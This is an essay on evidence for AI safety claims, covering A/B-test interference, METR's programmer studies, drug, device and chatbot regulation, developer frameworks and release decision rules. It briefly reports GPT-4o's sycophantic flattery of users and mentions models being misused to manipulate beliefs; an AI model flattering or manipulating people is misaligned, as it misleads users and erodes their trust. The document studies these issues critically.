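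The university has responded sensibly to an unclear result. It had planned to offer the assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*), but is now holding back while it works out what support the tool needs (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

The Maryland trial also does not show that AI fails at universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better supervised exam results among 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The trials differ in the students' age, the subject, the tool, the outcome and, most importantly, what teachers did. Weighting the results by student characteristics cannot adjust for most of those differences.

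A claim about an AI tutor should include how much students used it and how teachers built it into lessons, and should be considered out of date when either changes much. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, and it has since redesigned the site to start the tutor automatically during practice. If low use explains the Tennessee result, the redesign makes that result more out of date than a better language model would.

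### Effects on people in the other group

An A/B test assumes that one person's version doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Statisticians call such effects interference, and they can make the test miss harm completely. Suppose a company gives the warmer chatbot to a random half of the students at a school. Those who get it go out less, but the chatbot makes up for the lost company, so their own use doesn't make them lonelier. Their friends do become lonelier, because they get fewer invitations. A student's loneliness score rises by 6 points if all of her friends have the update and by 3 if half of them do.

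| Share of students with the update | Average loneliness, update | Average loneliness, old version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | – |
| Half | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| All | 36 | – | – |

During the test, both groups are 3 points lonelier than they would have been without it, so the company sees no difference between them. Releasing the update to everyone would make people 6 points lonelier.

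A cluster experiment solves this by randomizing whole groups of people who affect one another. If the company gave the update to everyone at half of the schools and no one at the others, it would compare 36 with 30 and find the full effect of 6 points. Clustering reduces precision, though, and the clusters have to contain most of the relationships. If a fifth of each student's friends went to other schools, and half of those friends had the update, the averages would be 35.4 and 30.6, and the measured effect would shrink to 4.8 points.

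In a switchback experiment, everyone in one place switches between versions together at random times. This suits systems whose effects fade quickly, such as software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Moving one patient up the queue moves others down, so a trial that randomized individual patients could mistake delays caused by the software for the normal wait and overstate its benefit. A hospital could switch the software on or off each day at random and compare outcomes for all arriving patients. It should exclude the first hours after each switch, when some patients are still waiting in a queue arranged by the other system. A switchback would not work for studying loneliness, because damaged friendships would not recover before the next switch.

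An AI system can harm people who never use it. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a randomized trial that gave teachers an AI assistant and found that their students felt less motivated to learn. According to FutureEd, the harm was worst among students whose teachers were already weaker, and those students also scored lower on standardized final exams. A study that surveyed only users would have included the teachers, who may have welcomed the help, but not the students.

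Fraud victims are harder to find because they could be anyone. If scammers use a chatbot to write to strangers, the company's logs contain the scammers' conversations but no record of who lost money. An A/B test could still detect an increase in fraud if the company traced each fraud report to the account that sent the message and compared reports per account on the two versions, though it would miss unreported fraud.

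A claim based on an A/B test should state what share of people had the update during the test, what unit the company randomized, and whether anyone measured outcomes for non-users. If only 5% of students had the new version, the test is weak evidence about a school where everyone has it. For harms that spread between people, the claim should expire when use grows well beyond the level tested.

### When nobody will go without AI

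A comparison with "no AI" needs people who are willing to work without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that it began to run out of such people (METR, 2026). In its first study, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

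METR started a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR advises against reading the change from +19% to −18% as a measure of how much AI had improved in a few months.

More programmers were now refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. Some were less likely to finish a task when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Time measurements also became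 unreliable because people worked on other things while an AI agent was running.

If AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of 100 equally long tasks and 50% on the other 40, the average saving is 23%. If programmers withhold from the experiment 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining 70 is (60 × 5 + 10 × 50) / 70, or about 11%. Even with perfect randomization within those 70 tasks, the estimate would be about half the true average for all 100. METR thinks its own estimates probably understate the speed-up for the same reason, and calls its data very weak evidence of the size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions that deliberately lean towards large effects, which gives a rough idea of how much selection might be lowering METR's estimates.

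METR is considering several new designs. More people might comply if experiments were shorter and paid more. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop programmers from choosing their own, but the work would be less like what they normally do. Randomly assigning each programmer, rather than each task, to AI or no AI would also reduce the problem of task choice, but more programmers would refuse and the estimates would be less precise.

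The absence of some people from METR's studies hid a benefit. The same problem could hide harm in an experiment that paid people to give up a companion chatbot.

A trial can also lose its control group if people assigned to it use similar products. Students in the Maryland trial could use other AI tools whether or not their course had the assistant. Suppose a chatbot makes its users 2 points lonelier than having no chatbot, but 40% of the control group uses a similar one. The measured difference falls to 1.2 points, making the product look safer than it is. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty at the end so that participants admit to cheating. These measures can help prevent or measure cheating, but removing the cheaters from the analysis, which some also proposed, would bring confounding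 back.

A company that wants to compare its product with no AI should do so early, while enough people still live without AI. It should report how many people refused to take part and why, what the control group actually used, and how many participants broke the study's rules. A safety claim based on this comparison should expire once most of the people it covers would switch to another AI system if the product were unavailable. The company then needs a new study that compares its product with that substitute.

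A claim should include the date of its evidence. METR (2025) recounts that it originally titled the main graph of its first study "AI Slows Down Developers," then added as much context as would fit so that readers wouldn't overgeneralize. By early 2026, METR believed AI was probably speeding developers up. The short title would have been out of date in under a year, but a title that names early-2025 tools and experienced open-source developers is still accurate.

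## What regulators and developers require today

In the United States, a company must run controlled experiments before selling a new drug, but it can release a general-purpose chatbot to millions of people without running any. The evidence required depends on the product's legal category and sometimes on its advertising. A chatbot sold as a treatment for anxiety disorders is a medical device, but the same chatbot sold as a way to manage stress may not be.

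### New drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies different standards to a drug's effectiveness and its safety. Under the U.S. Code, a company needs "substantial evidence" that its drug works, which must come from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations by qualified experts. For safety, the company must have done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", and the FDA must refuse to approve the drug if the results "do not show that such drug is safe". An inconclusive safety study therefore counts against the drug, as it would in a non-inferiority test.

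The law sets no margin for harm, though. The FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, so a cancer drug can count as safe even if it kills some patients. A company that says its chatbot update adds at most 1 case of severe distress per 10,000 users is making a narrower claim, and benefits to other users can't make that claim true.

The main requirements for a drug study in *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, are a written plan, a control group, assignment (ordinarily random) that makes the groups comparable, protection against bias, such as blinding, and a reliable way to measure the outcome. The control group can get a placebo, another dose, no treatment or a treatment known to work. Researchers can also use past patients as controls, but usually only in special cases, such as when the disease predictably kills or the drug's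 effect is obvious, as with a general anaesthetic.

AI companies would struggle to meet some of these rules for drug trials. A company that wants to show its drug is similar to an existing one has to assess whether its study could have detected a difference, so reporting "no significant difference" is not enough. The drug also has to be standardized, so that the result applies to a specific product. A chatbot trial would fail an equivalent rule if the developer changed the model halfway through.

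The FDA long expected two such trials for most drugs. In February 2026, two of its top officials announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, write that this evidence could come from laboratory science, animal studies, related drugs or real-world data. The law has allowed approval based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, but companies were unsure when the FDA would accept it.

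An inert drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). Prasad and Makary present this case for two trials but reject it, arguing that the second trial matters less now because developers understand how their drugs work and seldom test inert ones.

The argument depends on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach this stage, and each one that works has an 80% chance of passing any trial. If only 100 work, 22% of the drugs that pass a single trial are ineffective, compared with 0.9% of those that pass two. If 500 work, the figures are 3% and 0.1%. Good confirmatory evidence would lower the single-trial figures.

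A single trial would probably not be enough for a chatbot under Prasad and Makary's criteria. They write that the FDA may ask for more studies if a treatment works in a vague or nonspecific way, or if the trial measures a short-term or surrogate outcome. Nobody knows exactly how a chatbot affects loneliness, and most chatbot trials last only a few weeks.

The new default is not a binding rule. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency developed and announced the change. In June, the agency issued a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), labelled "not for implementation", and took comments until September.

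The draft concerns effectiveness. King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026) points out that a drug with enough evidence of benefit may still need a larger, longer or additional trial to answer safety questions.

### AI medical devices

US law classifies software that diagnoses or treats a disease as a medical device, and the requirements are usually lighter than for drugs. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The evidence is often a test on recorded cases, such as old X-rays, rather than a trial that follows patients. Comparing each device with an earlier one also risks biocreep, in which small losses of safety build up.

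Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, counted 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026. None was for using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) to treat a mental health condition. The FDA has cleared other kinds of psychiatric software. In July, for example, it cleared Motivista, which isn't conversational AI, for some symptoms of schizophrenia alongside a clinician's care.

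Many mental health chatbots avoid FDA review by making only wellness claims. The agency's wellness policy, revised in January 2026, covers low-risk products that claim to help with concerns such as stress management. According to Moen, a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder disqualifies a product. A company can therefore change its legal obligations by rewriting its advertisement, even if the same people keep having the same conversations with the chatbot.

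Through its TEMPO pilot, the FDA also lets companies offer some digital devices before authorization while they collect data on how the devices perform. The pilot covers devices that patients use alongside supervised outpatient care for conditions including depression and anxiety. FDA (2026) announced the first participant in July.

In August, the agency published a discussion paper called *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It sorts devices by how much they do on their own and by how bad the consequences of a wrong answer could be. Advice on a rash from poison ivy would be low risk, and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would be high. The maker would first test the finished device on benchmarks, including whether it recognizes emergencies and stays within its intended use. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the options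 for a second stage, called clinical confirmation:

- Run the device on past patients' records.
- Run it in shadow mode, where its answers don't affect care.
- Have it talk to actors playing patients.
- Have clinicians judge its answers.
- Follow real patients in a prospective study.

A prospective study measures what happens to patients who use the device, but it shows the device's effect only if it has a suitable comparison group. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA as writing that clinical confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". For open-ended answers, the FDA's discussion paper suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". A clinician is the right comparator if the device replaces one, but not if its users would otherwise have searched the internet.

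The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one frozen version, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Both points are true, but the monitoring methods in the paper are repeated benchmarks, clinicians' reviews of sampled answers and checks for drift. These can show that the device's answers have got worse, but they have no comparison group, so they can't show whether users are worse off than they would have been without the device. Accepting more uncertainty before launch would make more sense if the FDA also required a holdback or a randomized rollout.

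It may not happen soon. Lenz writes that the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to make the same exchange for other devices, although its guidance allows it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds no sign that the agency wants a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, and says a formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

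### Advertising claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what American companies say about their products. A company needs "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about health or safety, meaning research that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept. Under the FTC's 2022 guidance on health products, claims of health benefits generally need randomized trials. These principles also apply to a chatbot company that never deals with the FDA. It needs evidence before it advertises that its chatbot doesn't worsen depression, but the rule doesn't require it to investigate the question if it makes no claim about depression.

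In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising* reports that accuracy fell to about 53% outside academic writing. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained or adjusted only for academic text (Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*), so the accuracy claim lacked external validity. The final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence when it makes a claim, and to keep that evidence.

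An outsider can check a text detector in an afternoon, but checking a claim about users' distress takes an experiment or the company's own data. The FTC can demand information that a company already holds. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to explain how they assess, monitor and reduce harms, especially to children and teenagers (PYMNTS's *FTC Orders Major Tech Firms to Disclose AI Chatbot Practices* (2025)). Such an order can reveal unpublished results only if someone has already run the study.

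### Europe and the UK

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, exams or credit decisions. Providers must test these systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 60 lets providers of many such systems test them in real-world conditions before sale, normally for up to six months, with an approved plan and participants' informed consent. But this real-world testing is optional, and the Act doesn't require it to include a control group. A company could therefore comply with Article 60 without learning whether its hiring software treats applicants worse than the recruiters it replaces.

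After a high-risk system goes on sale, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The reasonable likelihood condition matters more, because a provider can rarely establish a causal link in a single case. Neither article requires the provider to estimate how much the system raises the rate of such incidents.

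The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

A general-purpose or companion chatbot is usually not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers chatbots, but a regulator has to show that a company broke it. The company doesn't have to show beforehand that its chatbot is safe, as a drug company does for a new drug.

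In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes an evidence framework for digital health products, which it revised in 2022 to cover AI better. The framework sets out what health services should expect from suppliers, but it isn't a licence to sell. Tier A covers software that saves staff time or money without directly affecting patients' health, such as a scheduling tool. Tier B products inform people or help them communicate or keep a health diary. Tier C products diagnose or treat a condition, or guide care. For Tier C, NICE expects good-quality studies that compare the product with current care in a setting relevant to the UK, and a plan for tracking performance after purchase. The comparison with current care makes this closer to a testable safety claim than anything in the AI Act. But the studies mainly have to support the product's claimed benefits,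 and a study large enough for that may be too small to rule out a rare harm.

### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have moved faster than the federal government on companion chatbots, but their laws mostly require precautions rather than evidence that the precautions work. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to have a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a human.

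California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to publish their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts and, for users they know are minors, to add reminders to take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

That count will be hard to interpret. If referrals double, the chatbot may be distressing more people, or it may have twice as many users or a better detector. A company could also lower its count by making its detector worse. The state would learn more if companies also reported the number of users, the share of real cases the detector finds, and the same figures for users randomly assigned to an older version.

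In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. No trial result would exempt a company from the ban.

| Rules | What the company has to support | Comparator | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, new drugs | The drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks | Placebo, another dose, no treatment, a known treatment or, rarely, past patients | Controlled trials, usually randomized | Before sale |
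| FDA, devices under 510(k) | The device is as safe and effective as a similar one | A device already on sale | Often tests on recorded cases | Before sale |
| FTC | Its own advertising claims | Depends on the claim | Competent and reliable scientific evidence for health and safety | Before the claim |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The remaining risks are acceptable | None required | Tests against preset thresholds, then monitoring | Before and after sale |
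| NICE, Tier C | The product delivers its claimed benefits | Current care | Good-quality comparative studies | Before a health service buys it |
| California, companion chatbots | It has a procedure for suicidal users | None required | Yearly count of crisis referrals | After release |

### What developers ask of themselves

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of risk. These frameworks mainly concern catastrophes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 1,400 extra suicides a year in the earlier example would probably fall short of that definition, and suicide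 isn't one of the tracked risks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly focuses on weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind came closer to measuring effects on people in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It has studied this in experiments with human participants. But the framework covers the risk that someone could misuse a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, not the risk that ordinary use makes people lonelier.

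System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, cover effects on users more often, but mostly by scoring the model's replies. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release. Anthropic tests how Claude responds to people who mention suicide or self-harm. Developers should run such tests, but like benchmarks, they don't measure what happens to users. The A/B comparison in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card involved live users, but it measured how often the model was sycophantic, not how the users were doing.

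A developer could add one page to each system card without changing its framework. The page would list the serious harms the developer measured in its A/B tests, with the comparator, margin and confidence interval for each. It would also list the harms that the tests were too small to rule out.

### Who can check the evidence

A company that measures its effects on users can still keep the results to itself. According to court filings by US school districts suing Meta, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta ran a deactivation study called Project Mercury with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then ended the project and internally dismissed the findings as tainted by negative media coverage of the company, although one of its researchers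 wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study showed only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit. The objection is reasonable, because deactivation studies are prone to demand effects. But it is a reason to design a better study, for example by comparing people with different expectations or measuring outcomes that are harder to fake. The filings give the plaintiffs' side, so they don't settle why Meta ended the project. Outsiders could have judged both explanations if Meta had registered the study beforehand and committed to publishing the result.

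Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which means more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern risks to society in the EU, including serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being, or how well the company reduces those risks. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and give the results of A/B tests as an example of data that researchers may request.

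Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could let researchers check whether a company's guardrail metrics included distress, and how precise the results were. But it covers only existing data and doesn't require companies to run experiments. It also applies to a chatbot only if the service, or its search function, is designated as a very large online platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the 45 million threshold for designation.

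In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. These four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

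These arrangements go much further than a company's own summary of its tests, but the four groups specialize in what models can do, how they behave and how they work internally, not in users' health. An assessor could read every safety test of a new model without learning whether it makes users more distressed. To check that, the assessor would need an agreed scope that includes the company's A/B tests and holdbacks, with both published and discarded results. METR would be well suited to this work because it has run randomized experiments on how AI affects programmers.

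## How high the bar should be

Better access lets outsiders see a company's evidence, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose the company with the warmer chatbot has run only the small study described earlier, with 100,000 users per version. The study found 0.2 extra cases of severe distress per 10,000 users, with a confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.0, and the company tolerates an increase of at most 1 per 10,000. Two people who accept these numbers can still disagree about releasing the update because they have different views on who should bear the risk while the evidence is weak.

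### A trial before wide release

Some critics want AI systems to meet a standard like the one for new drugs. The argument has four premises:

- Users can't judge the risk themselves, because a harm to 1 person in 10,000 is invisible to nearly everyone.
- Without a comparison group, the company can't see such a harm either.
- A company that profits from a release has little reason to look for harm.
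- When people can't judge a risk, someone should check it before they face it.

If all four are true, the company should produce randomized evidence before most people get the system. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, told Fortune that OpenAI was engaged in "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He exaggerated when he added that no other industry could do this, since social media companies also change their products without prior trials.

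The main difficulty is the number of people a trial needs. Ruling out 1 extra case in 10,000 requires about 1.6 million people per version, and a trial of that size is already a wide release. With 5,000 people per version, a trial of a harmless update would have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of about 18 per 10,000, which would nearly triple the usual rate. The company may also replace the model before a long trial ends.

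Supporters can reply by asking for less evidence before release and more afterwards. A trial with a few thousand people can rule out a large average rise in depression or loneliness, and a randomized holdback can then test for rarer harms. This is the best version of the position, but supporters who adopt it must give up the idea that a company can prove a chatbot safe before most people use it.

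### Releasing in stages and learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends nearly the opposite approach, which the company calls iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected AI to become transformative in a sudden leap, but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is a modest step beyond the last, the problems found in one help predict the problems of the next. OpenAI adds that laboratory tests can't reveal every danger and that gradual releases give society time to adapt. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

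Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, but that some new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. OpenAI partly agrees. It cautions in its post that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and says it may limit a riskier model to trusted users.

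OpenAI is right that some harms appear only in real use, but a company learns about them only if it measures them. OpenAI found out about GPT-4o's sycophancy within days because the flattery was obvious. It couldn't find out how much distress the update caused, because it wasn't yet searching conversations for distress. Learning about harms is a good reason to release a system only if the company has chosen a comparison group and started counting those harms.

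A clean record can also mislead. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the calculation behind the rule of three, nine successes are compatible with a failure risk of up to 28% per launch.

Economists have modelled how fast to adopt a technology with unknown harms, and their answers depend on how people learn about those harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society can learn about the risks over time, and finds that adoption should be gradual. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that if people learn only by using the technology, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The case for faster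 adoption is stronger when society can reverse it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways of learning. In its model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator about a technology that may be good or bad, and gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. The company can't shrink the technology once it has expanded it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. At each date, she caps the technology's scale at the level she would choose herself, given what she has learned so far. The company may go slower. If it does so for private reasons, society does at least as well as it would have with the regulator in charge.

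For a chatbot, such a limit might cap the number of users and rise as the confidence interval for harm narrows. A real regulator would have to guess at many things that are known in the model, including the size of the benefits and harms. But the speed limit works without the company's private information, which addresses the common complaint that officials know too little to set good rules.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a simpler procedure. The regulator chooses between immediate release and a limited test, then uses any test results to approve or withdraw the system. They find that taxing harmful systems would not work as well, partly because the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs about how risky their systems are.

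### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Many people would ask for less evidence about a new button colour than about a companion chatbot for teenagers. Chou and colleagues apply this principle inside companies. A model that screens ideas only has to separate the promising ones from the rest, while evidence for a launch should reliably measure the size of the benefits and harms.

A simple decision rule makes the principle exact. Let B be the benefit of releasing a system if it is safe, L the loss if it isn't, and p the probability that it isn't. Releasing it is better on average than withholding it when

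(1 − p) × B > p × L

which is the same as

p < B/(B + L)

If the loss would be 19 times the benefit, the company should release the system only if the probability of harm is below 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. At 5%, the expected gain (95% × 1) equals the expected loss (5% × 19). If the loss would equal the benefit, the threshold is 50%.

This 5% threshold applies to the probability of harm given everything the company knows, including how worrying the update looked before the study. It is separate from the usual 5% level for statistical significance. Suppose 20% of updates like this one raise distress by exactly the margin and the rest are harmless. A non-inferiority test passes about 2.5% of the harmful ones and 80% of the harmless ones, so an update that passes has a 0.8% chance of being harmful. If 90% of such updates were harmful, one that passed would have a 22% chance of being harmful, well above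 the threshold.

A company could abuse the rule by underestimating L, most of which falls on other people. If the company puts the loss at 3 times the benefit, its threshold is 25%, so it can release an update with a 10% chance of harm. A regulator who puts the loss at 19 times the benefit would block the same update. Companies should therefore publish their estimates, and for serious harms someone else should set L.

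Others doubt that anyone can estimate p. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that putting a probability on the risk from human-level AI isn't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate it. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a company that releases a system is still acting as if p were below the threshold, and outsiders can ask why it believes that.

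### When nobody can undo the harm

The rule above compares releasing a system with never releasing it. Companies can usually also wait and learn more, and that option matters most when the harm would be permanent. Suppose the loss is 19 times the benefit and the probability of harm is 4%. Releasing the system now is worth 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 19 = 0.20, so the release passes the rule. But if a study could determine whether the system would cause the harm, and the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.86, more than four times as much.

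When the choice is between releasing now and waiting for the study, B in the rule is the benefit lost to the delay. The threshold then falls from 5% to 0.1/(0.1 + 19), or about 0.5%. If the company could repair the harm, it could release the system during the study and lose much less than 19.

OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but rolling back a model can't undo a death it has already caused. The permanent harm therefore depends on how many people use a system before the company notices the problem, which is another reason to start with a small group. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, it can't roll back the release at all, because it can't take back the copies.

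### Releasing a system without calling it safe

If the company starts with no view about the size of the update's effect, its small study leaves a 29% chance that the increase in distress exceeds the tolerance. Suppose the update also fixes a fault that sometimes produces dangerous medical advice, so its benefit if safe is three times the loss if it isn't. The company should then release it, because release is justified as long as the chance of exceeding the tolerance is below 75%. But if the company also announced that the update keeps the increase in distress within the tolerance, that claim would have a 29% chance of being false.

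Fixing the medical advice raises B, but it doesn't make that statement any truer, and other people will use the statement to make their own decisions. A parent whose child doesn't need medical advice may think the loss would be 19 times the benefit, and so want the probability of harm to be below 5%. If she reads only that the update is safe, she can't tell that the company accepted a much higher risk for a reason that doesn't apply to her. To let her decide for herself, the company could instead say that it released the update to fix the medical advice, and that its study doesn't rule out an increase in severe distress of up to 3 per 10,000 users.

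### What waiting costs

Withholding a good system also harms people, but they rarely know it, so they don't complain. If the trial of the Mexican mental health app is a guide, keeping the app from 100,000 similar women would leave about 2,700 more of them with severe depression. Waymo's figures imply that replacing 100 million miles of its driving with average human driving would cause about 310 more injury crashes, or about 190 without its correction for unreported crashes. A regulator who counts only the harm a released system might do will set the bar too high.

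But a company that says delay would hurt people is also making a causal claim, and should support it as well as it would support a safety claim. The American maternal health chatbot was meant to help, but after a year it had not measurably reduced anxiety or depression. The harm from delay also depends on what people use in the meantime. People waiting for a chatbot update still have the old version, so they lose only the difference in benefit between the two.

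A randomized release can reduce the harm done by waiting, because half of the people get the system at once. If the company or clinic can't serve everyone immediately anyway, choosing the first users by lottery adds no delay overall.

### Whether randomized trials deserve their rank

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright reject the idea that randomized trials have a special status. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), they argue that the best method depends on the question, what people already know, and how serious different mistakes would be. They also point out that an unbiased estimate can be far from the truth. In a reply to their critics, *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), they compare unbiased estimates to the shots of an archer who never hits the target but whose errors average out to zero, because she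 misses by two feet to the left half the time and two feet to the right the other half.

The statistician Stephen Senn thinks this criticism misses the purpose of a trial. A trial provides an estimate and a measure of its likely error, which already allows for chance differences between the groups. Deaton and Cartwright worry that, among billions of genetic differences, the only one that matters might be unevenly split. Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, compares this to arguing that six sixes in a row aren't rare because, after five sixes, the chance of another is one in six. His advice, borrowed from the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to balance the groups on what you know and randomize the rest.

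Senn is right about chance imbalances, but he prefers the other half of Deaton and Cartwright's paper, on using a trial's results elsewhere. A trial shows that something worked for the people in it. To predict whether it will work for other people, researchers need to know why it worked, and they have to learn much of that in other ways. The AI tutor that students in Tennessee seldom opened is an example.

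Deaton and Cartwright also argue that insisting on a trial can lead to deaths. Their example is ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns with a dangerous lung condition. In its inventors' early work, the death rate fell from 80% to 20%. The inventors then ran a trial in which each success with a treatment made the next baby more likely to get that treatment. One baby got conventional care and died, and 11 got ECMO and lived. Doctors still wanted a standard trial. In that trial, four of the ten babies given conventional care died, and none of the nine given ECMO did.

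The doubters had some reason to distrust the old death rate, because only 40% of the babies on conventional care died in the last trial. But even with a 40% risk of death, 11 babies in a row would survive only about 1 time in 280. The evidence for ECMO was already strong, which supports Deaton and Cartwright's view that doctors should have given earlier knowledge more weight.

Claims about chatbots rarely have such evidence. The effects are small, their causes are poorly understood, and Facebook's advertising data are an example of how adjustment can fail badly even with thousands of characteristics. Deaton and Cartwright also accept that randomization is appropriate when there is good reason to doubt the experimenters' good faith. A company testing its own product may be honest, but outsiders can't easily check its judgment about which differences between users matter. The company should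 therefore randomize when it compares two versions, and use other evidence to argue that the result will hold for new users.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side prevails when the evidence is inconclusive. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thinks the company has been shifting it. In 2019, OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in steps. In a post, OpenAI attributes this caution to an expectation that AI would advance in a sudden leap. Brundage, who helped plan the release, wrote on X that it was an early case of iterative deployment. He fears the company will now keep releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger (Nolan).

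Brundage's description is harsh, since OpenAI also writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. But it is close to the truth for ordinary distress, because the post leaves launch criteria mainly to the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't track that harm.

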